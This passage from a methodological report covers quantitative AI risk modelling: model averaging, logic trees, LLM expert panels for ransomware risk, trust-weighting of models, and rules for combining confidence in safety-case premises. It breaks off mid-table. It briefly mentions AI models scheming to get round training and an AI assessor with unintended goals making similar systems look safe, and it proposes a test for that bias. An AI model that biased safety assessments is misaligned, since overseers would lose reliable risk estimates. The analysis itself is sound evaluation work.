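Experts can also disagree about how to build the risk model itself. Bayesian model averaging deals with this by using a linear pool of the risk models' answers, in which each one's weight is the probability that it is the correct one given the data so far. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) derives it from the law of total probability. If P(harm | Mₖ) is the answer of risk model k, then

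P(harm) = Σ P(harm | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ | data).

The weights are earned. After each observation, the analyst multiplies every risk model's weight by the probability it had given to what happened, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Suppose three risk models put the yearly chance of a major AI-enabled attack at 1%, 5% and 30%, and they start with equal weights. If no such attack happens, the weights change as follows:

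| | Weight of 1% model | Weight of 5% model | Weight of 30% model | Pooled yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 12% |
| After 3 quiet years | 45% | 39% | 16% | 7.2% |
| After 10 quiet years | 59% | 39% | 2% | 3.1% |

Ten quiet years almost eliminate the 30% model, but favour the 1% model over the 5% model by only 1.5 to 1. The record is almost useless for telling smaller risks apart. It favours a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 by only about 1.1 to 1, though the two could easily lead to different decisions. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same for ten years, which is unrealistic when AI systems change every few months.

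Model averaging works well for weather because forecasters get a new outcome every day. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which it produced well-calibrated forecasts with narrower ranges than the raw set of weather models. They also point to its use in climate science and the study of infectious diseases. For AI catastrophes there are no outcomes to learn from, so any weights have to come from someone's judgement, which makes model averaging another way of pooling opinions.

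### Logic trees for earthquakes

Seismologists have had to combine the judgements of experts and models for decades, because nuclear plants need to withstand earthquakes too rare to appear in local records. In the late 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States reached very different average estimates for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), set up partly in response, published guidelines in 1997 on how to run such studies and handle disagreement among experts.

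These studies organise the disagreement in a logic tree. Each branching point is a question that the science hasn't settled, each branch is a possible answer, and the experts give every branch a weight. Every path through the tree is a complete risk model, and its weight is the product of the weights along the path. Here is a simplified example with two questions and invented numbers:

| Largest possible earthquake | How fast shaking fades with distance | Weight of the path | Yearly chance of damaging shaking |
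|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (60%) | Quickly (70%) | 42% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Moderate (60%) | Slowly (30%) | 18% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Large (40%) | Quickly (70%) | 28% | 4 in 10,000 |
| Large (40%) | Slowly (30%) | 12% | 10 in 10,000 |

The weighted average is 3.1 in 10,000. The path with the least weight contributes 39% of that, so a small change to its weight affects the average more than detailed analysis of the path with the most weight. Analysts therefore report the spread of results as well as the average.

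Under the SSHAC guidelines, the weights are meant to reflect the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold after considering the evidence, rather than a vote among the participants. The more demanding kinds of study include workshops where experts defend and challenge the competing models while reviewers observe. These procedures make the weights easier to defend, but they are still judgements. Seismologists have an advantage over people who model AI risk because they can check parts of the tree, such as how fast shaking fades, against recordings of many smaller earthquakes.

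### Several risk models for AI

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where a consensus was emerging that AI needs several risk models instead of one, partly because different decisions need different models. A regulator deciding whether a system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is clear around that threshold, but to choose between safeguards it needs a model that represents how each safeguard interrupts an attack.

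The other reason for using several risk models is uncertainty about which assumptions are right. Jackson and colleagues argue that if risk models with different assumptions give similar answers, confidence in those answers should increase. If the answers differ, comparing the risk models can show which assumption causes the difference. They add that two risk models might give different estimates of the expected damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order, and that for many decisions the ranking is enough.

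When risk models agree on an answer, their agreement reduces doubts that come from the assumptions on which they differ, but not doubts that come from an assumption they all share. As an important example, Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Few modellers try to account for such correlations because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

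Suppose an attack has five steps and, for each step, there is a 50% chance that an AI system is good enough to help. If these chances are independent, there is a 3% chance that it can help with all five. If a system that is good enough for one step is always good enough for the rest, the chance is 50%. Ten risk models could all give 3% because they all assume independence, even if they differ in every other detail.

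Shared data can cause the same problem. One set of cyber risk models that Jackson and colleagues describe relies mainly on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate how much AI helps attackers. If those benchmarks miss an important ability, every risk model based on them will miss it too. The workshop considered building risk models from standard, reusable parts. This would save work and make the results easier to compare, but it would copy any mistake in a part into every risk model that uses it. A group that wants its agreement to count as evidence should list the assumptions that all its risk models share, then build at least one model that rejects the most doubtful of them.

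Equal weighting can still give some risk models unearned weight. If three models produce risk estimates of 1%, 5% and 30%, the average is 12%. If the developer adds two slightly different versions of the 1% model, the average falls to 7.6% without any new evidence about the risk. Grouping similar models and giving each group one share of the weight would prevent this, but someone has to decide which models are similar.

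Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see whether the result changes much, or test whether the same inputs stay the most important when different experts supply the numbers. They can also review parts of a risk model separately, which is easier than validating all of it. The first two checks can expose a fragile risk model, but a model can pass both and still be wrong about the world. Checking parts of the model against real data is more promising, because some parts have outcomes that can be observed. A company can measure how long its staff take to answer an alarm at night, for example, even though nobody can observe how often AI causes a catastrophe.

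When nobody can justify the weights, it is better to give decision-makers each risk model's result and main assumptions than only the average. A regulator with a 10% limit should want to know that one of the three risk models gives 30%, and what would have to be true for that figure to be right.

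## Language models as members of an expert panel

Risk models require many estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out to estimate how much AI would add to the damage from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Their risk model had ten uncertain quantities, each at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to give fifty estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them in a second round. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed covered one of the nine risk models. For the other eight, they used an LLM panel, which treats several runs of one or more large language models as a panel of experts.

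The main attraction of using language models is that it saves time and money. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware exercise with five simulated experts in eleven minutes, for $11. They say a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months.

### How an LLM panel works

Lorenz and Fritz follow the Delphi procedure, but language models play both the experts and the facilitator:

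1. The analyst writes a persona for each panellist, such as a malware specialist from an anti-virus laboratory, a former intelligence analyst or a compliance officer.
2. Each panellist receives the same prompt, which describes the quantity, the evidence and the conditions to assume. It replies with an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons, without seeing the other answers.
3. Another run of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
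4. The panellists read the summary and revise or confirm their estimates.
5. A program combines the final answers, usually by taking the mean or the median.

The questions are conditional. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the ransomware study, gives the example of asking how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to succeed in developing a given type of malware, if a certain test task is the hardest coding task the system can solve. A system "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Once experts have answered this for several tasks, an analyst can turn a new system's test results into an estimate of risk.

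An analyst can also repeat the exercise with one thing changed, such as the evidence, the wording or the language model. People remember their first answers and tend to stay close to them, but a new run of a language model starts with no memory of the last one.

### An early test on a safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried a language model panel on a safety case in February 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model even then, to simulate 50 experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. The panel answered each question in up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points.

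They first tried the panel on 100 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, partly because it gave less extreme probabilities. But calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster who answered 35% to every question would be well calibrated if 35 of the 100 events happened.

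They then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in a cyber safety case was justified, and ran the whole procedure ten times:

| Defeater | Average estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
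| Overall scores miss real abilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 points |
| Enhancements to the model are hard to see | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and get round their training | 19% | 5 points |

Barrett and colleagues welcome the small spread as a sign of consistency. It shows that the procedure is repeatable, but repeatable estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. All ten runs used the same model, personas and questions, so any systematic error in the model affected every run. Averaging 50 answers also reduces the spread by removing much of the random variation. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, would reduce it further. At a temperature of zero, the ten runs would be almost identical but no more accurate.

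The weighting has a similar flaw. Panellists whose answers changed least between rounds counted most, even though the purpose of several rounds is to let experts change their minds when they hear a good argument. A panellist that answered 70% every time would have a standard deviation of zero, and the formula would give it unlimited weight.

Seven quite different worries all scored between 62% and 73%, which is also suspicious. Perhaps they really are about equally likely, but the model may simply give a probability of about two thirds to any worry that sounds plausible. Asking it about some defeaters that investigators had already confirmed or ruled out would help distinguish these explanations.

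Variation within the panel was more informative. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed more, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053).

### Nine people and five simulated experts

The ransomware study allows a direct comparison between human experts and an LLM panel. The nine human experts followed the IDEA protocol, giving estimates in two rounds with a discussion run by superforecasters in between. The LLM panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas, and it answered only once because a second round hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in trials. One likely reason is that discussion helps people by bringing out evidence that only some of them have, whereas five runs of one model draw on the same knowledge.

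The LLM panel's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker gets into a network, were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. The closer agreement on probabilities may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Both groups also saw the same baseline figures for a world without AI, which would have brought their answers closer together.

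These differences matter because the risk model multiplies together the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts, the chance of success and the damage. If a panel gets the chance of success right but puts the other three factors at half their true values, the total is an eighth of what it should be. In some cases, the human experts' figures implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the LLM panel's.

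The LLM panel's estimates were also less uncertain, and they differed less from one another than the human experts' estimates did. As the imagined AI became more capable, the human experts' estimates left more room for extreme losses, which makes sense for systems that nobody has seen. The LLM panel's estimates did not show this pattern.

In two of the other risk models, one about espionage and one about ransomware attacks on large companies, the results implied that giving attackers current AI would *reduce* the expected damage. This was partly because the panel predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another reason, which the best guesses alone would not reveal, was that its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed the small chance of very large losses and so lowered the average.

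The LLM panel sometimes predicted a smaller effect from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though, according to the prompt, this system could also solve the easier ones. Some of the human answers were questionable too. One person gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They compared people with language models on only one of the nine risk models, and the human answers may be wrong as well. When the two panels disagree by a factor of ten, the comparison can't show which panel is closer to the truth.

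### Testing an estimator when nobody can check its answers

A question like "How likely is this criminal group to succeed if it has this AI system?" asks for a rate under assumed conditions. Nobody can observe that rate, and a single successful attack is compatible with almost any value of it. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that tests can show that an estimator of such quantities is bad, but can't prove that it is good. They therefore look for necessary conditions, properties that any reliable estimator must have. They propose two:

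- On similar questions with known answers, its estimates are accurate and well calibrated.
- Relevant evidence moves its estimates in the right direction, and taking the evidence away makes them worse.

An estimator that fails either test is disqualified. Agreement with human experts counts only as supporting evidence, because the experts could be wrong.

For the first test, they used three sets of cybersecurity tasks on which other researchers had already measured the success rates of AI agents. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the rest, and asked it to estimate the missing one. For panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.91 and 0.98. The panels' average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' success rates. Two open models did about as well,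 but a third, Llama-4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on one set.

Some of those correlations overstate the panel's skill. In one set, BountyBench, agents were far better at repairing security flaws than at finding them, so guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79 without any knowledge of the agents. Within a single type of task, the panel's correlation was about 0.71.

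The ranges did much worse than the estimates, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. The panellists gave "plausible" ranges with no stated level of confidence, so there was no specific rate the ranges should have achieved. But an analyst who treated them as 90% ranges would be badly overconfident.

For the second test, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the names of the agents and tasks with neutral labels, so the panel saw only numbers. On the other two sets, Cybench and CyberGym, the correlations fell to −0.22 and −0.40. (Uninformed guesses near the average should produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores.) Restoring the names and descriptions raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.92.

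Most of that improvement came from the agents' names, and task descriptions alone made little difference. The panel did well largely because the models knew which AI products were strong. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without showing any other scores, the models' errors were about three to four times as large, so the models hadn't simply memorised the results.

Passing these tests is strong evidence of reliability only if an unreliable estimator would probably fail them. A model could easily be good at ranking AI products but bad at predicting how criminals will behave.

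In the ransomware exercise, the baseline was ten groups of attackers. The human experts' median estimate of the number of groups with the most capable AI was 30, while GPT-5.1 gave 27 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave 175. Both models listed the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, so their reasons didn't explain why one answer was more than six times the other. The LLM panels generally agreed with people on scenarios near a known baseline and diverged from them on scenarios further away. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known study of melting ice sheets, both LLM panels estimated about 65 mm of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts had estimated 120 mm.

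Human experts face the same difficulty, since Cooke's seed questions are also substitutes for the real ones. In an earlier study of AI and malware, two human panels disagreed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. It would be unfair to reject LLM panels for lacking a proof that no human panel has ever had. But LLM panels need a wider range of substitute questions, including some about what attackers and companies did.

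### A ransom question with two meanings

One disagreement between the human and LLM panels came from different readings of the question. The ransomware worksheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000. The question then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five panellists in each of the two LLM panels multiplied the figures and started from $165,000.

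The study's designers wanted estimates of the amount paid by victims who do pay, but the literal wording arguably favours the lower figure. When Lorenz and Fritz stated explicitly that only victims who pay should count, every panellist's estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

In the original study, some of what looked like caution about AI may have come from a different reading of the worksheet. The lower starting figure is 70% below the higher one, which matches the largest gap that Murray and colleagues found between their LLM panel and their human experts. Their panel used a different model, so the match could be a coincidence.

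Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its answer. The written reasons would not always have revealed it. In its reasons, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote only things like "modest increases" and never gave the figure of $165,000. If a safety case includes a panel's stated reasons but not the traces, its readers could lose the explanation for a number.

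Feedback between rounds made the Opus panel worse. The only Opus panellist to use the intended meaning began at $575,000, but moved to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed that its estimate was an outlier. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and suggested, correctly, that the others were confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the spread of first-round answers and from disagreement between different models, because the spread in the final round is too small.

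### Deciding how much weight each model gets

If an analyst uses several models, some will deserve more trust than others. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapt Cooke's idea of weighting experts by their answers to seed questions. They take the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct answer, and average these to get a score S for the model in that subject. In their standard version, the weight of model i is

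wᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σ exp(Sₘ),

where the sum covers all the models. This makes the weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to correct answers, so one confident mistake is costly. Suppose model A gives the correct answer 70% on all ten seed questions. Model B gives it 95% on nine of them but only 0.1% on the tenth. The geometric means are 0.70 and 0.48, so A gets 59% of the weight, even though B was more confident and correct nine times out of ten.

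In July 2026, Zheng and Zhang compared ways of combining language models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. With three strong models and an easier exam, the choice of method made little difference. With seven models of mixed quality and a harder exam, the panel answered 83.8% of questions correctly when all models had equal weight and 87.8% when they were weighted by trust scores. The best single model answered 88.0% correctly, but it was confidently wrong on 3.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% for the trust-weighted panel.

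Trust scores helped most when some panellists performed badly. In one test, five of the eight panellists were artificial ones that were confidently wrong about economics. The panel got 67% of the economics questions right with equal weighting and 89% with trust scores.

Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that analysts should keep weak models on the panel and calibrate every model, using questions with known answers to learn how far to believe each one. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the analyst can reverse its verdicts. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time adds nothing. Li tested this on four collections of paired answers, where the judges had to pick the better answer in each pair. Small panels of the most accurate judges did better than full panels before calibration, but the full panels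 usually did better after it.

The size of the gain is hard to believe, however. Li measures error by log loss, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. When a panel picks the wrong answer, it has given the right one a probability of at most 50%, so its loss on that question is at least 0.69. On one collection, the calibrated full panel had an average loss of 0.016, so it can't have been wrong more than about 2% of the time. Before calibration, the same panel was wrong 26% of the time. Calibration normally corrects a panel's confidence without turning so many wrong answers into right ones. It could correct that many answers if the right answer nearly always had the same code in the data, because the program could then learn the code rather than anything about the judges. The theoretical argument still stands, but these results support it only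 weakly until someone explains the discrepancy.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 70 forecasters, each a language model with a particular set-up, on real forecasting questions. They combined forecasts within 16 overlapping groups, using weights learned from past results. In 11 groups, the combined forecast of at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the group's strongest forecaster. But they identified the winning pairs from the test results, and only 28% of all weaker pairs did this well. With a simple average instead of learned weights, 6% did. Adding more models helped little. Some combination of three models succeeded in 12 groups, and some combination of four or five succeeded in 11.

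All three methods need questions with known answers that resemble the real ones. Peng and colleagues had more than 1,000 forecasts in common for each group and used half of them to set the weights. Someone assessing whether a company would follow its shutdown protocol might struggle to find ten similar cases.

Murray and colleagues expect language models to become better forecasters as their general abilities improve. That may be right, but a model's answers to seed questions don't show how far to trust its replacement. A developer that upgrades a model in its panel should therefore score the new one on seed questions too.

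### Many personas are not many experts

A panel of 50 personas that all run on the same model is less varied than its size suggests, because the personas share the same training data and the same gaps. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study, first-round estimates from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

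The choice of persona also made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security experts with five identical superforecasters, the estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points. Under the formula for correlated judges, a panel of 50 personas whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges.

Using models from several developers helps, and in the ransomware exercise it would have exposed the very large disagreement over the number of attackers. But it only partly solves the problem, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Peng and colleagues cite research showing that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that adding a somewhat weaker but more different model can improve a panel more than adding another strong one.

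### AI models judging AI systems

A language model assessing an AI system may also share that system's blind spots, especially if the same company built both. And if the model had goals its developers didn't intend, it might have a reason to make similar systems look safe.

The studies already contain some circularity. The levels of AI ability in Murray and colleagues' questions depend on a ranking of tasks by difficulty. For BountyBench, language models produced that ranking, and a human expert checked a sample. A panel of language models then used the ranking to estimate how dangerous an AI system would be. Lorenz and Fritz used one OpenAI model to classify the reasons another gave, and accept that this could introduce a small bias.

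So far there is no clear sign that AI models understate the dangers of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates than the human experts of how much AI would help ransomware gangs, but Claude Opus 4.1 often gave higher ones. These questions were about what criminals could do with AI, however, and bias might be more likely when the question is whether an AI system can be trusted. Barrett and colleagues' panel gave by far its lowest estimate, 19%, to the defeater that models scheme. This isn't evidence of bias, since many people would also have given a low number, but an independent panel should check this estimate before the others.

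Analysts could adapt the evidence-removal test to look for this kind of bias. They could give a panel the same description of an AI system several times, changing only the developer's name or, where the facts allow it, replacing "AI model" with "contractor". If the estimated risk falls when the system appears to be related to the assessor, the panel is biased. The test wouldn't detect a blind spot that affects every version of the description equally, so it can't replace assessors who aren't AI models.

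### Mixing people and models

Barrett and colleagues suggest combining human experts with an LLM panel by showing the experts the panel's estimates and reasons. The experts would add recent information and practical knowledge. This could help a lot, since many of the questions where the LLM panel differed most from Metaculus were about fast-changing politics, where a model's training data soon goes out of date. But Barrett and colleagues didn't test a mixed panel.

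People should give their own estimates before they see any from a language model, because they are likely to anchor on the LLM panel's number if they see it first. For the same reason, asking an expert to approve a finished list of AI estimates is a poor substitute for a mixed panel. Murray and colleagues had one expert review every value that their LLM panel produced. This is a good way to catch absurd answers, but a plausible error would probably pass. They acknowledge that reviewers of their baseline figures may have anchored on the values they were shown.

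An LLM panel can be more useful before the experts meet. Before nine specialists spent weeks on the worksheet, a panel costing about $11 could have revealed that the ransom question had two meanings. A panel can also produce rough values for the whole risk model, so that the analyst can find the few quantities that affect the result most and reserve the experts' time for those.

The panel's language models can be rerun to update estimates after the human experts have finished. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the ice-sheet study with measurements published since the original, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. A developer could rerun the models whenever an entry in its assumption register changes, and call the human experts back if the estimates change enough to affect the decision.

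## From confidence in the parts to confidence in the whole argument

After people or language models assign a probability to each premise of a safety case, an assessor has to work out how much confidence in the top claim these probabilities justify. This depends on how the premises relate to each other as well as how probable each one is.

### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

In a deductive step, the sideclaim W and the subclaims S₁ to Sₙ together guarantee the conclusion C. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as all of them being true at once:

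P(C) ≥ P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ).

The conclusion can be more probable than all the premises being true together, because it can be true even if one of them is false. In the seven-day example, a developer that takes two days to detect an attack instead of one still meets the deadline if it revises the safety case in four days instead of five.

If the premises are independent, the probability that they are all true is the product of their probabilities. Two premises at 90% each give 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

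The other simple rule adds up the doubts, and it works however the premises are related. The chance that at least one premise is false can't be more than the sum of their separate chances of being false. If d is the doubt about each premise, then

P(all true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

If an assessor has 90% confidence in each of two premises, confidence that both are true should be at least 1 − (0.1 + 0.1), or 80%. It is exactly 80% if the premises never fail together. If they sometimes do, adding the doubts counts those cases twice, and the real figure is higher. This rule doesn't require the claims to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. When the doubts add up to more than 100%, the assessor can only conclude that confidence is at least zero.

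The probability that all the premises are true also has an upper limit, which is the probability of the least probable premise. Two premises at 90% therefore have between an 80% and a 90% chance of both being true. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 81%, which is near the bottom of the range but can still be too high if one premise tends to fail when the other holds.

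Bloomfield and Rushby once argued that assessors could multiply the probabilities they assign to a safety case's premises without worrying about whether the premises are independent. They reasoned that every claim in a sound case has to be true, so an assessor judging one premise assumes that the others hold, and these conditional probabilities can be multiplied exactly. This works only if assessors do make that assumption, so the questions put to them have to state it.

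### What the rules give for the seven-day claim

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on the seven-day claim, using made-up numbers. For each subclaim they multiplied confidence based on the evidence by confidence in a sideclaim, such as that a drill resembles a real emergency:

| Subclaim | Given the evidence | Sideclaim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
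| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The product of the three confidences is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. The doubts (52%, 19% and 44%) add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a lower bound of zero. The Fréchet upper bound is 48%. From these three numbers alone, the chance that the developer meets all three deadlines could be anything from 0% to 48%.

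The 22% also excludes the sideclaim that no time passes between the three tasks. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in that sideclaim at 80%, and including it reduces the product to 17%.

They then asked how much confidence each component needs for the whole argument to reach 95%. The example has seven components: three judgements based on evidence, a sideclaim for each, and the sideclaim about delays. If all seven are equally doubtful, the sum of doubts allows each a doubt of 5%/7, or 0.71%, so each needs 99.29% confidence. The product rule requires 99.27%, the seventh root of 0.95. The two rules nearly agree because, with doubts this small, two components are rarely wrong at once.

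Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of these claims. Testing it would also take hundreds of seed questions, because an expert whose "99.3%" is accurate will be wrong in only about 1 in 140 such judgements. Yet small differences at this level matter. If confidence in each component were 98% instead, the product would be 87%.

A complete safety case has far more than seven components. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the parts of six published cases, including one for CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one for a ventilator. The cases averaged 370 parts, 110 of them items of evidence. If confidence in each of 110 items is 99.3%, multiplying the confidences gives 46% for the whole, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 23%. To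 reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.95% confidence in every item, or a doubt of roughly 1 in 2,000, before allowing for sideclaims.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby dropped the two rules

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) anticipated such low numbers in an early account of the product rule in *Assurance 2.0*. They suggested that multiplying confidence in 15 to 25 claims, each rated "high", might give only "medium" confidence overall. They also called the sum of doubts "often highly conservative".

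A more serious problem is that neither rule accounts for the structure of the argument. The product for the top claim is the product of all the numbers at the bottom, however the developer arranges the steps in between. Deleting part of the argument therefore raises the score even though the system has not improved. If the developer deletes the subclaim about revising the safety case, the product rises from 22% to 27%, and if it also deletes the one about detection, to 56%.

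Bloomfield and Rushby originally had two answers to the problem that an argument can score higher just for being shorter. First, deleting a necessary subclaim leaves a gap in the logic, which reviewers should notice. Second, the remaining evidence then has to support different claims, so people should reassess it and overrule the calculation where necessary. They also stressed that the absolute numbers meant little and were useful mainly for comparing arguments, but favouring shorter arguments distorts those comparisons.

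In a note added to the same paper in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew both rules for general use. Their December 2025 report explained why and proposed a replacement. They now think they had used one calculation for two purposes. For the logic to be sound, every subclaim has to be true. But a developer might include several subclaims because each covers a different hazard, or because each supports the same conclusion in a different way, and these two cases should affect confidence differently.

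In the new method, the assessor starts by imagining all the scenarios consistent with what they know. Bloomfield and Rushby call the scenarios in which the claim is false "concerns". Confidence is the total probability of the scenarios in which the claim is true. The assessor works upwards from the evidence to the top claim, asking at each step how much of the concern the subclaims together remove.

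### Diverse subclaims

Subclaims are diverse if they support the same conclusion on different grounds. Suppose a developer claims that a program has no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run. Such code is dangerous because a fault might make it run anyway, with unpredictable results. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%.

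For diverse subclaims, the assessor multiplies the doubts instead of the confidences. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, and confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying the confidences would have given 85.5%, which is lower than the confidence in either argument alone.

Multiplying the doubts is accurate only if the two arguments fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two subclaims, each held with 49% confidence. Multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the correct figure could be 49% if both subclaims remove the same concerns, or 98% if they remove entirely different ones.

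Calculating one step at a time makes it easy to miss a premise that two arguments share. Suppose the testing and the static analysis are both flawless but rely on the same specification, which has a 90% chance of being right. Each argument gets 90% confidence, and multiplying the two 10% doubts leaves 1% doubt, or 99% confidence in the claim. But if a wrong specification would make the claim false, confidence should still be 90%.

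The rule also leaves out the assessor's initial confidence. If the assessor was 90% confident before seeing any evidence, static analysis that leaves confidence at 90% has added nothing, so the two arguments together should give 95%, not the rule's 99.5%. If the assessor started at 50% and the evidence is separate, multiplying the odds gives 19 × 9 = 171 to 1, or 99.4%, which is close to the rule's answer. Bloomfield and Rushby's confirmation measures should show when an analysis has added nothing, but an assessor who skips them can still arrive at 99.5%.

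### Partitioned subclaims

Subclaims are partitioned if each covers a separate part of the problem. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a system faces two hazards, and 60% of the risk comes from the first alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Confidence that the system can cope is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The assessor takes a weighted average:

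0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 90.5%.

A sideclaim says that the parts don't overlap and that nothing is missing. With 99% confidence in that, the result is 89.6%.

The average is right for a claim about a single occasion, such as "the system will cope with the next emergency", because only one of the three situations will arise and a weakness in the other two won't matter. It shouldn't be used for the claim "the system can cope with every emergency", which is false if any of the three subclaims is false. Confidence in that claim can't exceed 80%, the lowest confidence in any subclaim, and is only 68% if the subclaims are independent.

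Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest the weighted average for arguments that go through a system's components one by one. The same objection applies when a program has three components and is correct only if all of them are.

An assessor can catch this mistake by asking whether the main claim could still be true if a given subclaim were false. If it couldn't, confidence in the main claim must not be higher than confidence in that subclaim. The diverse arguments pass this check, because a program can be free of unreachable code even if the static analysis was faulty.

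### Contained and cumulative subclaims

A subclaim is contained in another if it removes only concerns that the other already removes. For example, a developer might cite a long series of tests and a shorter series that repeats some of them. The shorter series adds nothing, so the assessor takes the larger of the two confidences.

Bloomfield and Rushby see no reason to build an argument like this on purpose. But the rule gives a cautious answer for diverse arguments when nobody can show that they are independent. For testing at 95% and static analysis at 90%, that answer is 95%. When the relationship between the arguments is unclear, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the result under each possibility and investigating further if the difference matters.

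Subclaims are cumulative if each one depends on the success of those before it, as in the seven-day example. The assessor multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(detect) × P(revise | detect) × P(take offline | detect and revise).

The result here is 22% again. The old product rule happens to be right in this case, and Bloomfield and Rushby now describe the figure as exact because the subclaims are worded conditionally. For instance, one subclaim is that the developer has five days to revise the safety case after someone detects the attack.

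The chain works even if the three tasks are dependent, which they probably are. Barrett and colleagues point out that the tasks may share a budget and staff, and that finishing the revision early leaves more time for the shutdown. But each later estimate must assume that the earlier tasks were finished on time. If the 56% is an overall estimate instead, it may be too low, because a team that has just met two deadlines is probably competent enough to meet the third.

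Even with the right conditional probabilities, 22% is the chance of meeting all three deadlines, whereas the top claim is only that the total is at most seven days. Experts could instead estimate how long each task takes, and the analyst could calculate the chance that the total is within seven days. This would give the developer credit for making up lost time. It would also include delays between tasks if the experts estimated those too.

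For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network like the one they built for the test oracle. Someone has to design the network for each argument, because a diagram of the argument doesn't show how its subclaims depend on each other.

### The same three numbers under every rule

The choice of rule can matter more than the numbers. Here are the results for three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

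| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
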